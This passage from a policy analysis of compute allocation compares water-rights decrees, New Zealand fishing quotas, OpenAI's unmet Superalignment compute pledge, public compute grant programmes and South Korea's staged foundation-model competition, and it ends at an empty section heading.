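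Rifkind instead recommended enough water for all the land on each reservation that could practicably be irrigated. In 1963 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed, reasoning that the reservations' future population and needs "can only be guessed". The land could be surveyed immediately, so the Court could provide for future needs without forecasting the population. A compute grantor could likewise base a company's limit on something measurable today, such as the capacity of its data centre's power connection, although a company can expand that connection more easily than a tribe can expand its reservation.

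In the late 1970s the tribes asked for more, arguing that the federal government, which had represented them in the original case, had failed to claim water for some irrigable land inside the reservations. The additional claims came to between 15 and 22 per cent of the original acreage. A new special master accepted them, but the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Arizona v. California* (1983), refused by five votes to three. The 1964 decree contained a clause that let the Court modify it, but the majority read the clause as covering only changed circumstances and issues not yet litigated. Water agencies in California and Arizona had planned around the original figures, and because the river had no surplus, any extra water for the tribes would have come from another user.

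The ruling gave other users the certainty that Rifkind had wanted, but the tribes bore the consequences of the government's mistake. The dissenting justices thought the balance of hardship favoured the tribes. The majority replied that the tribes could not yet use all the water they already had. In the worked example, too, a grant sized for the future sits partly idle for years and may still turn out too small.

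The Court also held that better irrigation technology was no reason to recalculate the acreage. It reasoned that such improvements would continue indefinitely, so a decree that followed them would never be final. That reasoning would be hard to apply to AI, because technical progress is the main reason a compute limit goes out of date. A clause that excluded technical progress as a ground for revision would prevent most of the revisions a regulator might need.

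Even this decree allowed adjustments if the disputed boundaries of the reservations were finally determined. In 1983 the Court granted water for land that judges had since confirmed as tribal, but not for land that the Secretary of the Interior had added through orders the states had had no chance to contest. Claims for the Fort Yuma reservation were still open in 2005, when a special master recommended approving settlements of them, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. California Consolidated Decree*. A compute grant could likewise set a fixed amount and list a few events that would reopen it, so long as the party that wants the increase does not decide whether one of them has happened.

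### An analogy from fishing: replacing tonnages with shares

New Zealand first issued fishing quotas as fixed amounts and later changed them to shares. In October 1986 it introduced individual transferable quotas, which are tradable rights to catch fish, for most of its fisheries. *ITQs in New Zealand* (Mace and Sissenwine, 1992) recounts that the government issued the quotas as fixed weights with no end date because it wanted to give the industry certainty. It also thought its catch limits were cautious, so it expected to sell more quota later. If a stock needed a lower limit, the government planned to buy quota back at the market price.

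Fixing the quotas did not prevent exaggeration, because fishers' past catches determined a permanent right. The government based each quota on the holder's average catch in the best two of three earlier years, and about 1,400 of the 1,800 fishers appealed against their figures. The catch histories for snapper added up to 12,200 tons, but the catch in the year before the quotas began was 8,600 tons. Some of the gap came from counting only each fisher's best years, and the stock may have been declining. But Mace and Sissenwine also thought it likely that the industry had inflated its catches in anticipation of the quotas. The government then spent NZ$42.4 million buying quota back, perhaps much of it for fish that nobody would have caught.

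The catch limits soon proved too high. In 1989 scientists estimated the largest catch that 110 of the fish stocks could sustain each year. For 82 of them, the estimate was less than 90 per cent of the limit in force. The limit for the largest stock of orange roughy, a deep-water fish, was three times the most optimistic estimate of its long-term sustainable catch. Buying back enough orange roughy quota would have cost between NZ$60 million and NZ$150 million. The government had planned a fund for such purchases but never set it up, and had spent the money from quota sales and royalties on other things.

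On 1 April 1990 New Zealand redefined each quota as a share of the annual catch limit. NZ Rock Lobster's *Quota Management System (QMS)* explains that, under the present system, an owner of 4 per cent of a stock's quota may take 4 per cent of the commercial limit. The government later cut the limit for one orange roughy stock from 12,000 tons to 1,900. The catch allowed to a holder with a tenth of that quota would have fallen from 1,200 tons to 190, and the government would not have had to buy back any quota.

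The change moved the cost of a bad estimate from the government to the fishers, who wanted compensation. The government froze royalty rates for five years and agreed to pay the royalties back to the industry. option4, a recreational fishing group, describes this as a staged process under the Fisheries Amendment Act 1990. The payments were smaller than the industry had expected, and it sued for NZ$150 million, then settled out of court.

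Shares made cuts affordable, but the industry still resisted them. The government had agreed to reduce the limit for the largest orange roughy stock by 5,000 tons a year until it reached a sustainable level, which scientists estimated at 7,000 to 9,000 tons. Mace and Sissenwine report that the government postponed the schedule when faced with opposition, even though the limit was still 23,800 tons and the evidence suggested that faster cuts were needed.

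Fish stocks are a better comparison for a total cap on AI training than for a public supercomputer, because they can collapse, while a supercomputer's pool of compute usually grows and a share of it mostly brings the holder more. A regulator capping AI training, like one setting a catch limit, would have to estimate a safe amount and might later find it too high. It would then have to cancel or buy back any permanent permits it had issued for a fixed number of FLOP. If it had issued shares instead, it could lower the total and every permit would shrink, although the holders would probably lobby against the reduction.

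### OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent

A grant does not grow if it is a percentage of a stock measured at a fixed date. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", and later promised the same 20 per cent "over the next four years". OpenAI added that it expected many teams to contribute to the work. It did not specify a unit, a yearly amount or the new team's share.

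The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute secured by July 2023. The team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed each quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budgets, but the sources said managers routinely turned this team down. Most of the sources said access worsened after the failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, in which the team's co-leader Ilya Sutskever had taken part. One said the problems had existed from the start. Jan Leike, the other co-leader, wrote on resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. In 2026 Tech Brew, summarising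 an investigation by the *New Yorker*, put the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. These methods give very different amounts because OpenAI was growing so fast. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* puts the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats as year-end figures. The table takes the 2023 figure as the "secured" stock and gives each amount with its share of OpenAI's capacity at the time.

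| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capacity | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW |
| 20 per cent of the 2023 stock, every year | 0.04 GW (20%) | 0.04 GW (6.7%) | 0.04 GW (2.1%) |
| 5 per cent of the 2023 stock, every year | 0.01 GW (5%) | 0.01 GW (1.7%) | 0.01 GW (0.5%) |
| 20 per cent of the current stock | 0.04 GW (20%) | 0.12 GW (20%) | 0.38 GW (20%) |

Under the most generous reading of the pledge, the share would have fallen by almost nine-tenths in two years without OpenAI breaking its word. If OpenAI had delayed most of the compute until the fourth year, that compute would have been an even smaller share of the company's total by then. The unit also matters. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* calculates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year and its power capacity threefold, because newer chips do more work per watt.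 If the team had kept a fifth of the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2023, it would have had about 1.2 per cent of the company's computing power two years later.

These calculations depend on whether "secured" included capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If it did, the original amount was larger than 0.04 GW. The distinction has since become important. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reported that the company had already passed its 2029 target of securing 10 GW in the United States, several times what it was using at the end of 2025.

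The shrinking share does not explain the shortfall that Kahn reported, because the sources compared the team's compute with the stock of July 2023. The team had a fixed promise and no way to enforce it. To make the entitlement grow, OpenAI would have had to promise 20 per cent of the compute it used each quarter and let somebody outside the quarterly budget process check that the team received it.

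## Granting public compute by application

Public compute programmes publish the unit, the amount, the end date and who decides, all of which OpenAI's pledge left open. A researcher or company asks for a stated number of hours, someone checks the request, and a computing centre opens an account on one of its machines. The account closes when the hours are used up or the grant period ends. Most programmes sort requests into tiers by size, with a quick technical check for small grants and expert review for large ones.

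### The programmes and their tiers

In the United States, ACCESS allocates time on a network of research computers, many of them funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF). It makes all but its largest awards in credits, which holders exchange for time on a particular machine. According to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, one credit is worth roughly an hour on one processor core or a gigabyte of storage, and a GPU-hour takes more credits.

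The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU) buys and runs supercomputers for the European Union and its partner countries. Its AI Factories combine these machines with training and support staff. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists 19 of them. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, handles applications.

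| Tier | Limit | Duration | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Explore | 400,000 credits | 12 months, or the length of the supporting grant | About 2 weeks |
| ACCESS Discover | 1.5 million credits | Same | About 2 weeks |
| ACCESS Accelerate | 3 million credits | Same | About 2 weeks |
| ACCESS Maximize | No general limit | 12 months | Half-yearly rounds |
| EuroHPC Playground | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days |
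| EuroHPC Fast Lane | 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU-hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | 10 working days after a cut-off date |
| UK Gateway | 10,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | Open all year |
| UK Rapid Access | 20,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | Open all year |
| UK Innovator (closed January 2026) | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours | 6 months | Projects began 31 to 56 days after closing |
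| UK AI open access (closed July 2026) | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | 6 or 12 months | Projects began at least 38 days after closing |

Some European limits differ between official sources. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* lists "up to 50,000 GPU hours" with no minimum, but *Get access to services and infrastructure of the AI Factory*, from the Czech national supercomputing centre IT4Innovations, gives a range of 10,000 to 50,000. If that minimum applies, a request for 7,000 hours exceeds the Playground's limit but falls below the Fast Lane's minimum.

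Sources differ more on the size of awards through a separate route for scientific projects. IT4Innovations lists 20,000 to 90,000 GPU-hours, while the National Competence Centre in HPC's *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same figures in node-hours. A node is one server, and EuroHPC's GPU nodes hold about four GPUs each, so the awards are roughly four times as large if the figures are in node-hours.

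The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US pilot programme specifically for AI, also grants compute by application. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Allocations* says that reviews usually take up to a month and that allocation holders request extra time through a ticketing system.

India's government subsidises rented compute instead of giving away time on its own machines. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private data-centre companies supply the GPUs and the government pays up to 40 per cent of an approved user's bill. It has also made much larger awards, including one in 2025 to the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national language model, reportedly with 4,096 H100s for six months. Running continuously, those chips would supply about 18 million GPU-hours, more than seven times the largest EuroHPC Large Scale award.

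### Who may apply

ACCESS accepts researchers in any field who work for a US institution, and graduate students may lead projects in the two smallest tiers. Companies can apply too, but they must be prepared to publish their results, which rules out confidential product development.

These rules can change during a grant. After an NSF notice in July 2025, ACCESS stopped accepting people without an institution, such as retired or self-employed researchers. It let them keep their existing allocations but stopped processing their requests for supplements, extensions or exchanges. Anyone who still held unexchanged credits could therefore no longer spend them.

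EuroHPC reserves its Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale routes for industry. Small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, pay nothing, while LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* directs other industrial users to a pay-per-use service. In return for access, recipients acknowledge the programme in publications, take part in events and file a final report, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*.

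UK awards are also free, but companies must meet part of the project's cost. UKRI's *AI open access call* capped the compute at 70 per cent of a small company's project costs for industrial research and 45 per cent for experimental development, which is closer to a product. A company whose compute was valued at £70,000 would need at least £30,000 of other eligible costs in the first case and about £86,000 in the second. If it later wanted three times the compute, its minimum contribution would also triple.

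### Estimating the need

Applicants usually estimate GPU-hours from a small test. If a start-up uses 150 GPU-hours to run 1 per cent of its training data through a model, the full run should take about 15,000. The start-up also has to allow for failed runs and for comparing designs, which the test does not measure. If it judges that these need another 25,000 hours, it will ask for 40,000 in total, most of which is based on judgement.

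Programmes offer small grants partly so that applicants can benchmark their code before applying for more compute, which is how UKRI describes its Gateway route. UKRI expected applicants for its larger Innovator route to have already used a Gateway award. If an applicant had not, UKRI treated the first month as a test and withheld the full award until the applicant had shown that its plan was feasible and would work at scale.

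ACCESS requires more justification for larger requests. Its *Project Types* requires only an overview for Explore, one page for Discover, up to three pages for Accelerate and up to ten for Maximize. Reviewers consider whether the method suits the question, whether the planned computations are necessary and sufficient, and whether the applicant will use the machine efficiently. They don't reassess the scientific merit of work that already has a peer-reviewed grant.

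### Review and award

Applicants to EuroHPC's two smallest industrial tiers do not compete with each other. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) commits EuroHPC to processing applications in the order they arrive and checking only eligibility and technical fit. An industrial panel judges Large Scale applications on innovation and impact.

The Maximize panel at ACCESS recommends an amount for each project without considering how many computing hours are available. If the recommendations far exceed the supply, staff apply a formula that cuts large awards more than small ones and gives priority to NSF-funded work. Applicants can appeal within four weeks, but if staff used the formula in that round, the appeal may have to wait for the panel's next meeting, about six months later.

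UKRI's open access call required applicants to review each other's proposals. Each applicant was assigned up to five proposals and was disqualified if it missed the scoring deadline. UKRI separated the reviewers into pools so that nobody could improve their own ranking by marking others down. It then sorted the proposals into three tiers and allocated hours to the top tier first, using a lottery if there were not enough for every proposal. If hours remained, middle-tier proposals could also receive them by lottery.

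An award often gives only a conditional right to computing hours. A computing centre must agree to exchange ACCESS credits for time on its machines, and it may decline when a machine is too busy. In Britain, UKRI sets usage quotas over the life of a project and may pause access for urgent national needs, though it promises as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling.

### Supplements, extensions and expiry

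ACCESS initially gives a project in any of its three credit tiers no more than half of the tier's limit. To get the rest, the holder must file a progress report of up to three pages. ACCESS calls the second half a supplement, but it does not take the project above the limit. The report must describe the work so far and how it will be finished, but the holder does not have to meet a performance target. South Korea's model-building competition is much harsher, because teams that fail a round lose their compute.

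A project that needs more than its tier allows can apply to move up. It first receives half of the new tier's total "minus the amount consumed" under the old tier, which is ambiguous. For a project that has used all 400,000 Explore credits and moves to Discover, which has a total of 1.5 million, this could mean 750,000 less 400,000, or 350,000 credits. It could also mean half of the difference between 1.5 million and 400,000, or 550,000 credits. The second reading seems more likely, because under the first a project that had used all its Discover credits would initially get nothing on moving to Accelerate. Either way, the old credits count towards the new limit, and a single research grant can never yield more than 3 million credits over its lifetime. Projects that need more can only apply to Maximize, where supplements have no set limit but depend on spare capacity.

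EuroHPC allows much less growth within a grant. Maj and Ciżnicki (2025), in *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking resources for Polish researchers*, explain that holders cannot renew Playground or Fast Lane awards. A Large Scale holder may have one extension, of up to three months and 10 per cent of the original hours. Maj and Ciżnicki, who work at Polish computing centres, see the limits as a way to keep hours circulating among users. The programme relies instead on new applications, which it handles quickly.

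DeepMark, a start-up that develops watermarks for AI-generated content, spent a year on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, under a grant for developing code. When it needed more compute, it applied again and received 5,000 GPU-hours for three months, according to NCC Montenegro's *DeepMark Approved GPU Resources through AI Factory Playground Access*. The earlier kind of grant ranges from 800 to 4,500 node-hours, or about 3,200 to 18,000 GPU-hours at four GPUs per node. DeepMark may therefore have received fewer GPU-hours the second time, although the second grant lasted only a quarter as long.

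ACCESS extends time more readily than compute. A project without a research grant can continue for up to five years in 12-month steps, within the same credit limit. A project with a grant can run for up to six months after the grant ends, and a Maximize project can be extended once, for up to six months.

Unused hours expire at the end of the allocation. Holders can move hours between machines within a project but cannot transfer them to another project. A Maximize holder that leaves many hours unused may get fewer the next year. A computing centre may also reduce the balance of a project that asks for an extension, and ACCESS notes that this happens most often to projects with a lot left. These rules recover idle hours but also penalise holders for admitting that their work is late. A team with half its allocation left in month ten might do better to run low-value jobs than to ask for an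 extension.

UKRI's guidance for the open access call has no procedure for supplements or for carrying over unused hours. Under the guidance, UKRI will not accept a significant delay to the start date, and the offer letter sets the remaining terms.

### A start-up whose need triples

Suppose the start-up that estimated 40,000 GPU-hours wants to use them within three months, which would keep about 18 GPUs running continuously. After two months, it finds that the project will take 120,000 GPU-hours in total.

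In the EU, the original request fits the Fast Lane, where applicants get an answer in four working days. The other 80,000 hours require a new application for Large Scale access. Cut-off dates fall about twice a month and the decision takes up to ten working days, so the start-up might wait about a month. Maj and Ciżnicki give a Playground or Benchmark award as the prerequisite for Large Scale access and do not mention the Fast Lane, so a cautious start-up would do its first test on a Playground grant instead.

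Applying for Large Scale access at the start would not have helped the start-up much unless it had asked for far more than it expected to use. The permitted extension to an original award of 60,000 hours would add only 6,000.

At ACCESS, the start-up's allocation would depend on the exchange rate between credits and GPU-hours, which differs by machine. At an illustrative 50 credits per GPU-hour, 40,000 hours would require 2 million credits, which falls in the Accelerate tier. The start-up would receive at most 1.5 million credits, or 30,000 hours, before its progress report. The full 120,000 hours would require 6 million credits, twice the Accelerate limit, so it would have to write a Maximize proposal and wait for the next half-yearly round. ACCESS advises Maximize holders to apply for renewal about three months before their allocation expires. If a new proposal takes as long, a start-up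 that had just missed a round could wait nine months. The start-up would also have to publish its work.

In Britain, the start-up's 40,000 hours falls between two tiers. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists Rapid Access for small firms, which provides up to 20,000 hours, and open access, which starts at 50,000. The start-up could request half the hours it needs or a quarter more than it needs. Its revised total of 120,000 hours fits the open access range, but the work must also fall within one of the government's priority fields and a call must be open. That call has been closed since July 2026. UKRI also points small firms to a separate Sovereign AI compute offer.

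In India the start-up would pay at least 60 per cent of the bill itself, so tripling its use would also triple its spending. Unlike a free grant, this gives it a reason not to exaggerate its need, but a start-up without investors may be unable to pay.

The European route works best for this surprise, even though its renewal rules are the strictest. Its small grants cannot be increased, but applying again takes only weeks.

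### Demand, supply and actual use

Public machines have little capacity relative to the largest awards offered on them. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists 5,448 Nvidia superchips for Isambard-AI, enough for about 48 million GPU-hours a year if they all ran continuously. The open access call offered 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of that. Five awards of the maximum size would have left 1 million for all other applicants.

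The same problem appears in Europe. For traditional supercomputing projects, the National Competence Centre in HPC listed 48,060 node-hours on the GPU section of Vega, a Slovenian machine. The minimum award was 25,000, so there was room for only one project. Leonardo's GPU section had 342,092 node-hours, and a single award could take 220,000 of them.

AI companies can also use only part of each European machine. EuroHPC typically distributes 35 to 50 per cent of a system's capacity through its own calls, according to Maj and Ciżnicki, and the host country or consortium controls the rest. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) limits the industrial AI routes to 30 per cent of EuroHPC's share, so companies get at most 10 to 15 per cent of a typical machine.

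EuroHPC will also award the winner of one competition up to 2.5 per cent of its overall computing capacity for a year (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Wood (2025), in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, counted 30,324 GPUs in operation and 27,104 more on the way. If every chip counted equally and ran all year, 2.5 per cent would be 6.6 million GPU-hours for the GPUs in operation, or 12.6 million with the others included. Even the lower figure is nearly three times the limit for a Large Scale award.

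Supply is growing quickly. EuroHPC expects its new machines to increase Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold, and the UK plans to expand the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. It is hard to judge from what the programmes publish whether demand will grow faster. ACCESS has a formula and UKRI a lottery because requests can exceed supply, but neither gives a rejection rate.

Published totals mostly measure what programmes have awarded. Wood reports 145 million node-hours for 2,334 EuroHPC projects since 2021, an average of about 62,000 each. That average combines short benchmark tests with year-long simulations, and it does not show how many of the hours were used. The best evidence of idle allocations is indirect. ACCESS has a specific extension for Maximize projects that have trouble using their hours, and gives unexpected staffing changes as an example. If programmes published hours used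 as well as hours awarded, it would be much easier to tell whether applicants overestimate their needs.

### Do tiers favour experienced applicants?

Critics often complain that allocation by application rewards people who can predict their needs and write good proposals. Commercial developers may find prediction particularly hard because their demand also depends on customers. Lemke and Schneider (2025), in *The European Union's AI Factories*, argue that EuroHPC's access routes cannot match private cloud services, where a company can pay to add capacity on demand. They expect the factories to suit research and medium-sized models better than commercial use beyond prototypes and fine-tuning.

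The programmes do well to require little writing for small grants. Explore requires only an abstract, and the Playground takes a brief application on a template. Discover applicants can request an advisory review to direct them to a suitable machine. First-come, first-served access favours people who hear about a programme early, but it does not require a persuasive case for the research.

The answer is weaker for large grants. UKRI's lottery reduces the advantage of a slightly better proposal, but only among proposals that have already passed expert assessment. The same call scored applicants on their previous use of GPUs, which makes sense for avoiding waste but puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Success in one competition can also help in another, since EuroHPC passes winners of certain European innovation awards without further evaluation and ACCESS's formula favours NSF-funded projects.

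Forecasting compute needs is a problem for both small and large grants. A Fast Lane holder that underestimates its need cannot extend the grant, but it can have a new application reviewed within weeks. A Maximize holder can request a supplement at any time, though in busy periods ACCESS may decline the request or hold it for the next half-yearly round. Shorter intervals between rounds would help more than a larger first award, because a developer that can reapply soon has less reason to request hours it may never use. A programme could also accept usage logs from a small grant as the main evidence for a larger one, which would favour applicants with a working system over those with only a well-written plan.

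## Reviewing a grant in stages and enlarging or ending it

Since 2025, South Korea has granted compute and data together in stages through its Independent AI Foundation Model project. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. The Ministry of Science and ICT wants Korean teams to build one from scratch that performs at least 95 per cent as well as the world's best. It supplies several teams with compute and data, reviews them about every six months, removes the weakest and gives the rest more chips.

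### What each team received

Fifteen consortia entered Korea's national AI foundation model project, according to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026). In August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The Korea Times' *Gov't to conduct 1st evaluation of national AI foundation model project* put the budget at about 200 billion won ($136 million) for chips, datasets and staff. The ministry planned to remove one team at each review until two remained, according to Asiae's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive*.

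| Stage | Teams | Government chips per team | Data support | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 2025 | 5 | 512 B200s or 1,024 H100s for three teams, none for two | 10 billion won of shared data, 20 billion of broadcast video, 2.8 billion per team | January 2026: two teams cut |
| January to July 2026 | 4 | Equivalent of 768 B200s | For Motif, the late entrant: 1.75 billion won, plus a share in 10 billion won of joint data | August 2026: one team cut |
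| August 2026 to January 2027 | 3 | About 1,000 B200s | | Due mid-February 2027: one team to be cut |
| Rest of 2027 | 2 | 1,000 GPUs | | |

The B200 is an Nvidia Blackwell chip. The ministry counts each B200 as two H100s, so its figure of 768 B200s represents 512 B200s plus 512 H100s. 768 B200s running for six months supply about 3.4 million GPU-hours, 40 per cent more than the largest EuroHPC award to a company.

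SK Telecom and Naver received no chips in the first stage because the government was renting the project's chips from them. Asiae reported that they would become eligible in the second half of 2026. The other three teams depended on these two competitors for their compute. Some of the three had trouble getting the rented chips to run at full speed, which the ministry called normal for large clusters, and the ministry moved the first review from December to January. A grantor can avoid this kind of dispute by counting the time until review from the day the chips pass a speed test instead of the date of the award.

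All five teams received data. The ministry bought the shared datasets once for all of them, so removing a team saves little on data, but its chips can go to another team. This affected how the grants grew. The roughly 3,000 chips that the ministry promised three teams in August 2026 would have been 750 each if split among four, slightly fewer than the 768 that Motif already had.

### The originality dispute

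In both reviews the ministry gave benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities) 40 points, expert judgement 35 and user judgement 25. LG led the first review with 90.2 points against an average of 79.7, and NC AI came last. The ministry also disqualified Naver, which had scored well enough to continue, for using image and audio components that contained another developer's trained weights. Kan and colleagues identify the components as parts of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

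Under the ministry's rule, a team could use open-source designs but had to train every part from newly initialised weights. Kan and colleagues write that the government had been unclear about this rule and settled it only after the teams had submitted their models. Naver said it had its own components and could swap them in at any time. However, it accepted the decision and did not appeal within the ten days allowed to both teams, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*.

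Originality was a condition of eligibility, so Naver was eliminated for failing it, whereas a weak benchmark score would have lost it only a few points. A condition with such severe consequences needs to be defined precisely before the work starts. The ministry could also have checked originality early, since an inspector can list a model's components before training is finished, and Naver could then have replaced the ones that failed.

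### A late entrant

The two removals left three teams where the plan called for four. On 23 January 2026 the ministry invited applications for the empty place, offering the same support as the other teams received but applying a stricter originality test. Asiae's *One More Elite Team to Be Recruited for 'Independent AI Foundation Model'* adds that the ministry could leave the place empty if no applicant won over a majority of the expert panel. In February the ministry chose Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 staff, narrowly ahead of another start-up, Trillion Labs.

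DigitalToday reported that Motif would develop its model from February to July and the other teams from January to June, with a common review in early August. Each team had six months, but LG and Upstage had already worked with government chips in an earlier stage. Motif's model still scored highest on the main benchmark. The late start may have hurt it more on practical use. Reviewers praised Upstage for connecting its model to the web portal Daum, and they praised SK Telecom for already using its model in large commercial services. A small company needs time to build such partnerships.

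Motif had also applied in August 2025, but the ministry turned it down. If the five original teams had kept their places for two years, the project would never have funded its best benchmark performer. That is a good reason to keep some places open at every stage, whatever happened to Motif afterwards.

### How the scoring decided the second review

On 18 August 2026 the ministry removed Motif and kept the other three. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII), which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. The other 15 came from a Korean state agency's tests of Korean language, safety and other areas. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) describes the rest of the scheme, in which ten outside experts gave up to 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for expected impact. Users gave up to 25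 points, with 15 from 49 heads of AI start-ups and 10 from 185 members of the public.

The ministry at first published only the best and average scores. After Motif objected, the ministry released the full results, which 장, 김 and 이 (2026) reported in *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"*. The last two columns below use rounded index scores to recalculate the totals under different rules.

| Team | AAII score | User points (of 25) | Official total | Total without users (of 75) | Total if the best AAII score earned all 25 points |
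|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 19.1 | 70.6 | 51.5 | 80.5 |
| Upstage | 37 | 18.1 | 69.9 | 51.8 | 80.3 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 18.9 | 69.0 | 50.1 | 77.7 |
| Motif | 47 | 14.1 | 65.8 | 51.7 | 78.9 |

Under either alternative, LG would have come last and Motif would have stayed in. The published figures fit a conversion of a quarter of a mark per AAII point. This reduced Motif's 16-point lead over LG to about 4 marks, which was one of Motif's complaints. Giving the best model full marks and scaling the others in proportion would have been just as easy to defend and would have roughly doubled the gap.

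The table also shows that a category's nominal weight is a poor guide to its influence. Experts controlled 35 points, but their highest and lowest totals were only 2.4 points apart, while users controlled 25 points and their totals differed by 5. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said the public's ten points had not changed the outcome, which fits the published figures, but the user category as a whole did change it. A reviewer can find such effects by testing the formula on made-up scores before announcing it.

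The users knew which company had built each model. 김 (2026) reports in *독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토* that some teams had asked for blind testing because a famous name might attract higher marks. The ministry had refused because users could identify a model by questioning it. Nobody has established whether Motif lost points this way, but the refusal is hard to defend, since hiding the names has little downside even if some users guess them.

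Developers can also train their models for the benchmarks. AfterQuery, a US data company, had advertised itself as the only data partner for Motif's model, and rivals suspected Motif of training for the test. Motif said the work was meant to improve the model's performance as an agent. The ministry consulted Artificial Analysis, which found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting. Industry critics replied that a tester who sees only a model's answers cannot tell how the developer trained it. Kan and colleagues accept that such tuning might have kept Motif from first place but call its last place "baffling". They also object that the expert criteria are opaque and favour large companies.

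The ministry responds that it wanted a model people would use, and that the teams had agreed to the criteria beforehand. This is a fair defence of the weights, but a less convincing one of how the ministry measured usefulness. 이 (2026), in *모티프 이의신청 결과 통보 임박, 독파모 최종전 영향 줄까*, cites a parliamentary research office that wanted the project judged on real adoption and market share, and an academic who replied that South Korea lacks the data to do so. 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, reports proposals from several academics, including Gachon University's Lee Seung-hyun, who would measure response time, running cost and results in workplace trials. Reviewers could collect all of these within a six-month stage.

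### The interval between reviews

A review every six months limits how long a training run can last. At 30 per cent of peak speed, and counting a B200 as two H100s, 768 B200s devoted to a single run perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, roughly a third of the estimate for GPT-4. A team that spends three of those months testing designs has half that computation left for the final model. The schedule therefore favours smaller models and methods that a team already knows.

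Motif's result suggests that this is less of a handicap than it sounds. Kan and colleagues estimate that the compute for its model, including experiments, cost about $15 million, and rank the model above the best American open models. A longer interval would also have a drawback. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon questioned whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier still suited a field that changes every three to six months.

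The planned South Korean award for a cybersecurity model would provide 256 B200s for ten months, with a review after five. That is about 1.9 million GPU-hours, a little over half of what Motif's chips could supply in six months. A single run could continue through the review if the reviewer accepted an unfinished model as evidence. In the foundation model project, experts already read training logs and test the finished models. Reviewers could use logs for a short check in the middle of a longer stage and leave the full comparison until the run is complete.

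### Appeals and what a removed team keeps

Motif filed its objection on 25 August, asking for detailed scores and a reassessment, but said it did not want to return to the competition. An official said the ministry would mainly examine whether the procedure or its form had been unfair, according to 서 (2026), *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*. The ministry had promised a decision within 15 days, and it notified Motif on 10 September, 16 days after filing, that it had dismissed the objection. 김 (2026), in *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*, reports that the notice apparently gave no reasons, though the ministry promised to explain them separately.

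Limiting appeals to procedure makes them fast and keeps the next stage on schedule, which matters when a delay would leave chips idle. But Motif's strongest complaints were about the conversion formula and the lack of blind testing, and a procedural appeal cannot correct a formula that the reviewers applied as written. The teams therefore need a chance to challenge the formula before the review.

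The choice of judges also drew criticism. Five of the eight people who selected Motif had judged earlier rounds of the project, according to *독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여* (최, 2026). Repeat judges know the project's history but may carry over earlier opinions. South Korea has few independent experts to replace them, and a competitor's employee argued that publishing judges' names would shrink the pool further.

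Motif lost its claim to government chips but kept its model, whose weights it had already published. Ryu ruled out special help, although Motif may apply to other programmes. Kan and colleagues fear that Motif may have to leave the country to find compute. A reviewer could soften the loss by letting a removed team keep a small allocation for a few months. Letting Motif keep a tenth of its grant, about 77 chips, would take roughly 26 from each remaining team's 1,000. That might be enough to maintain and improve a model that the public has already paid for.

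### Why the grants grew too slowly

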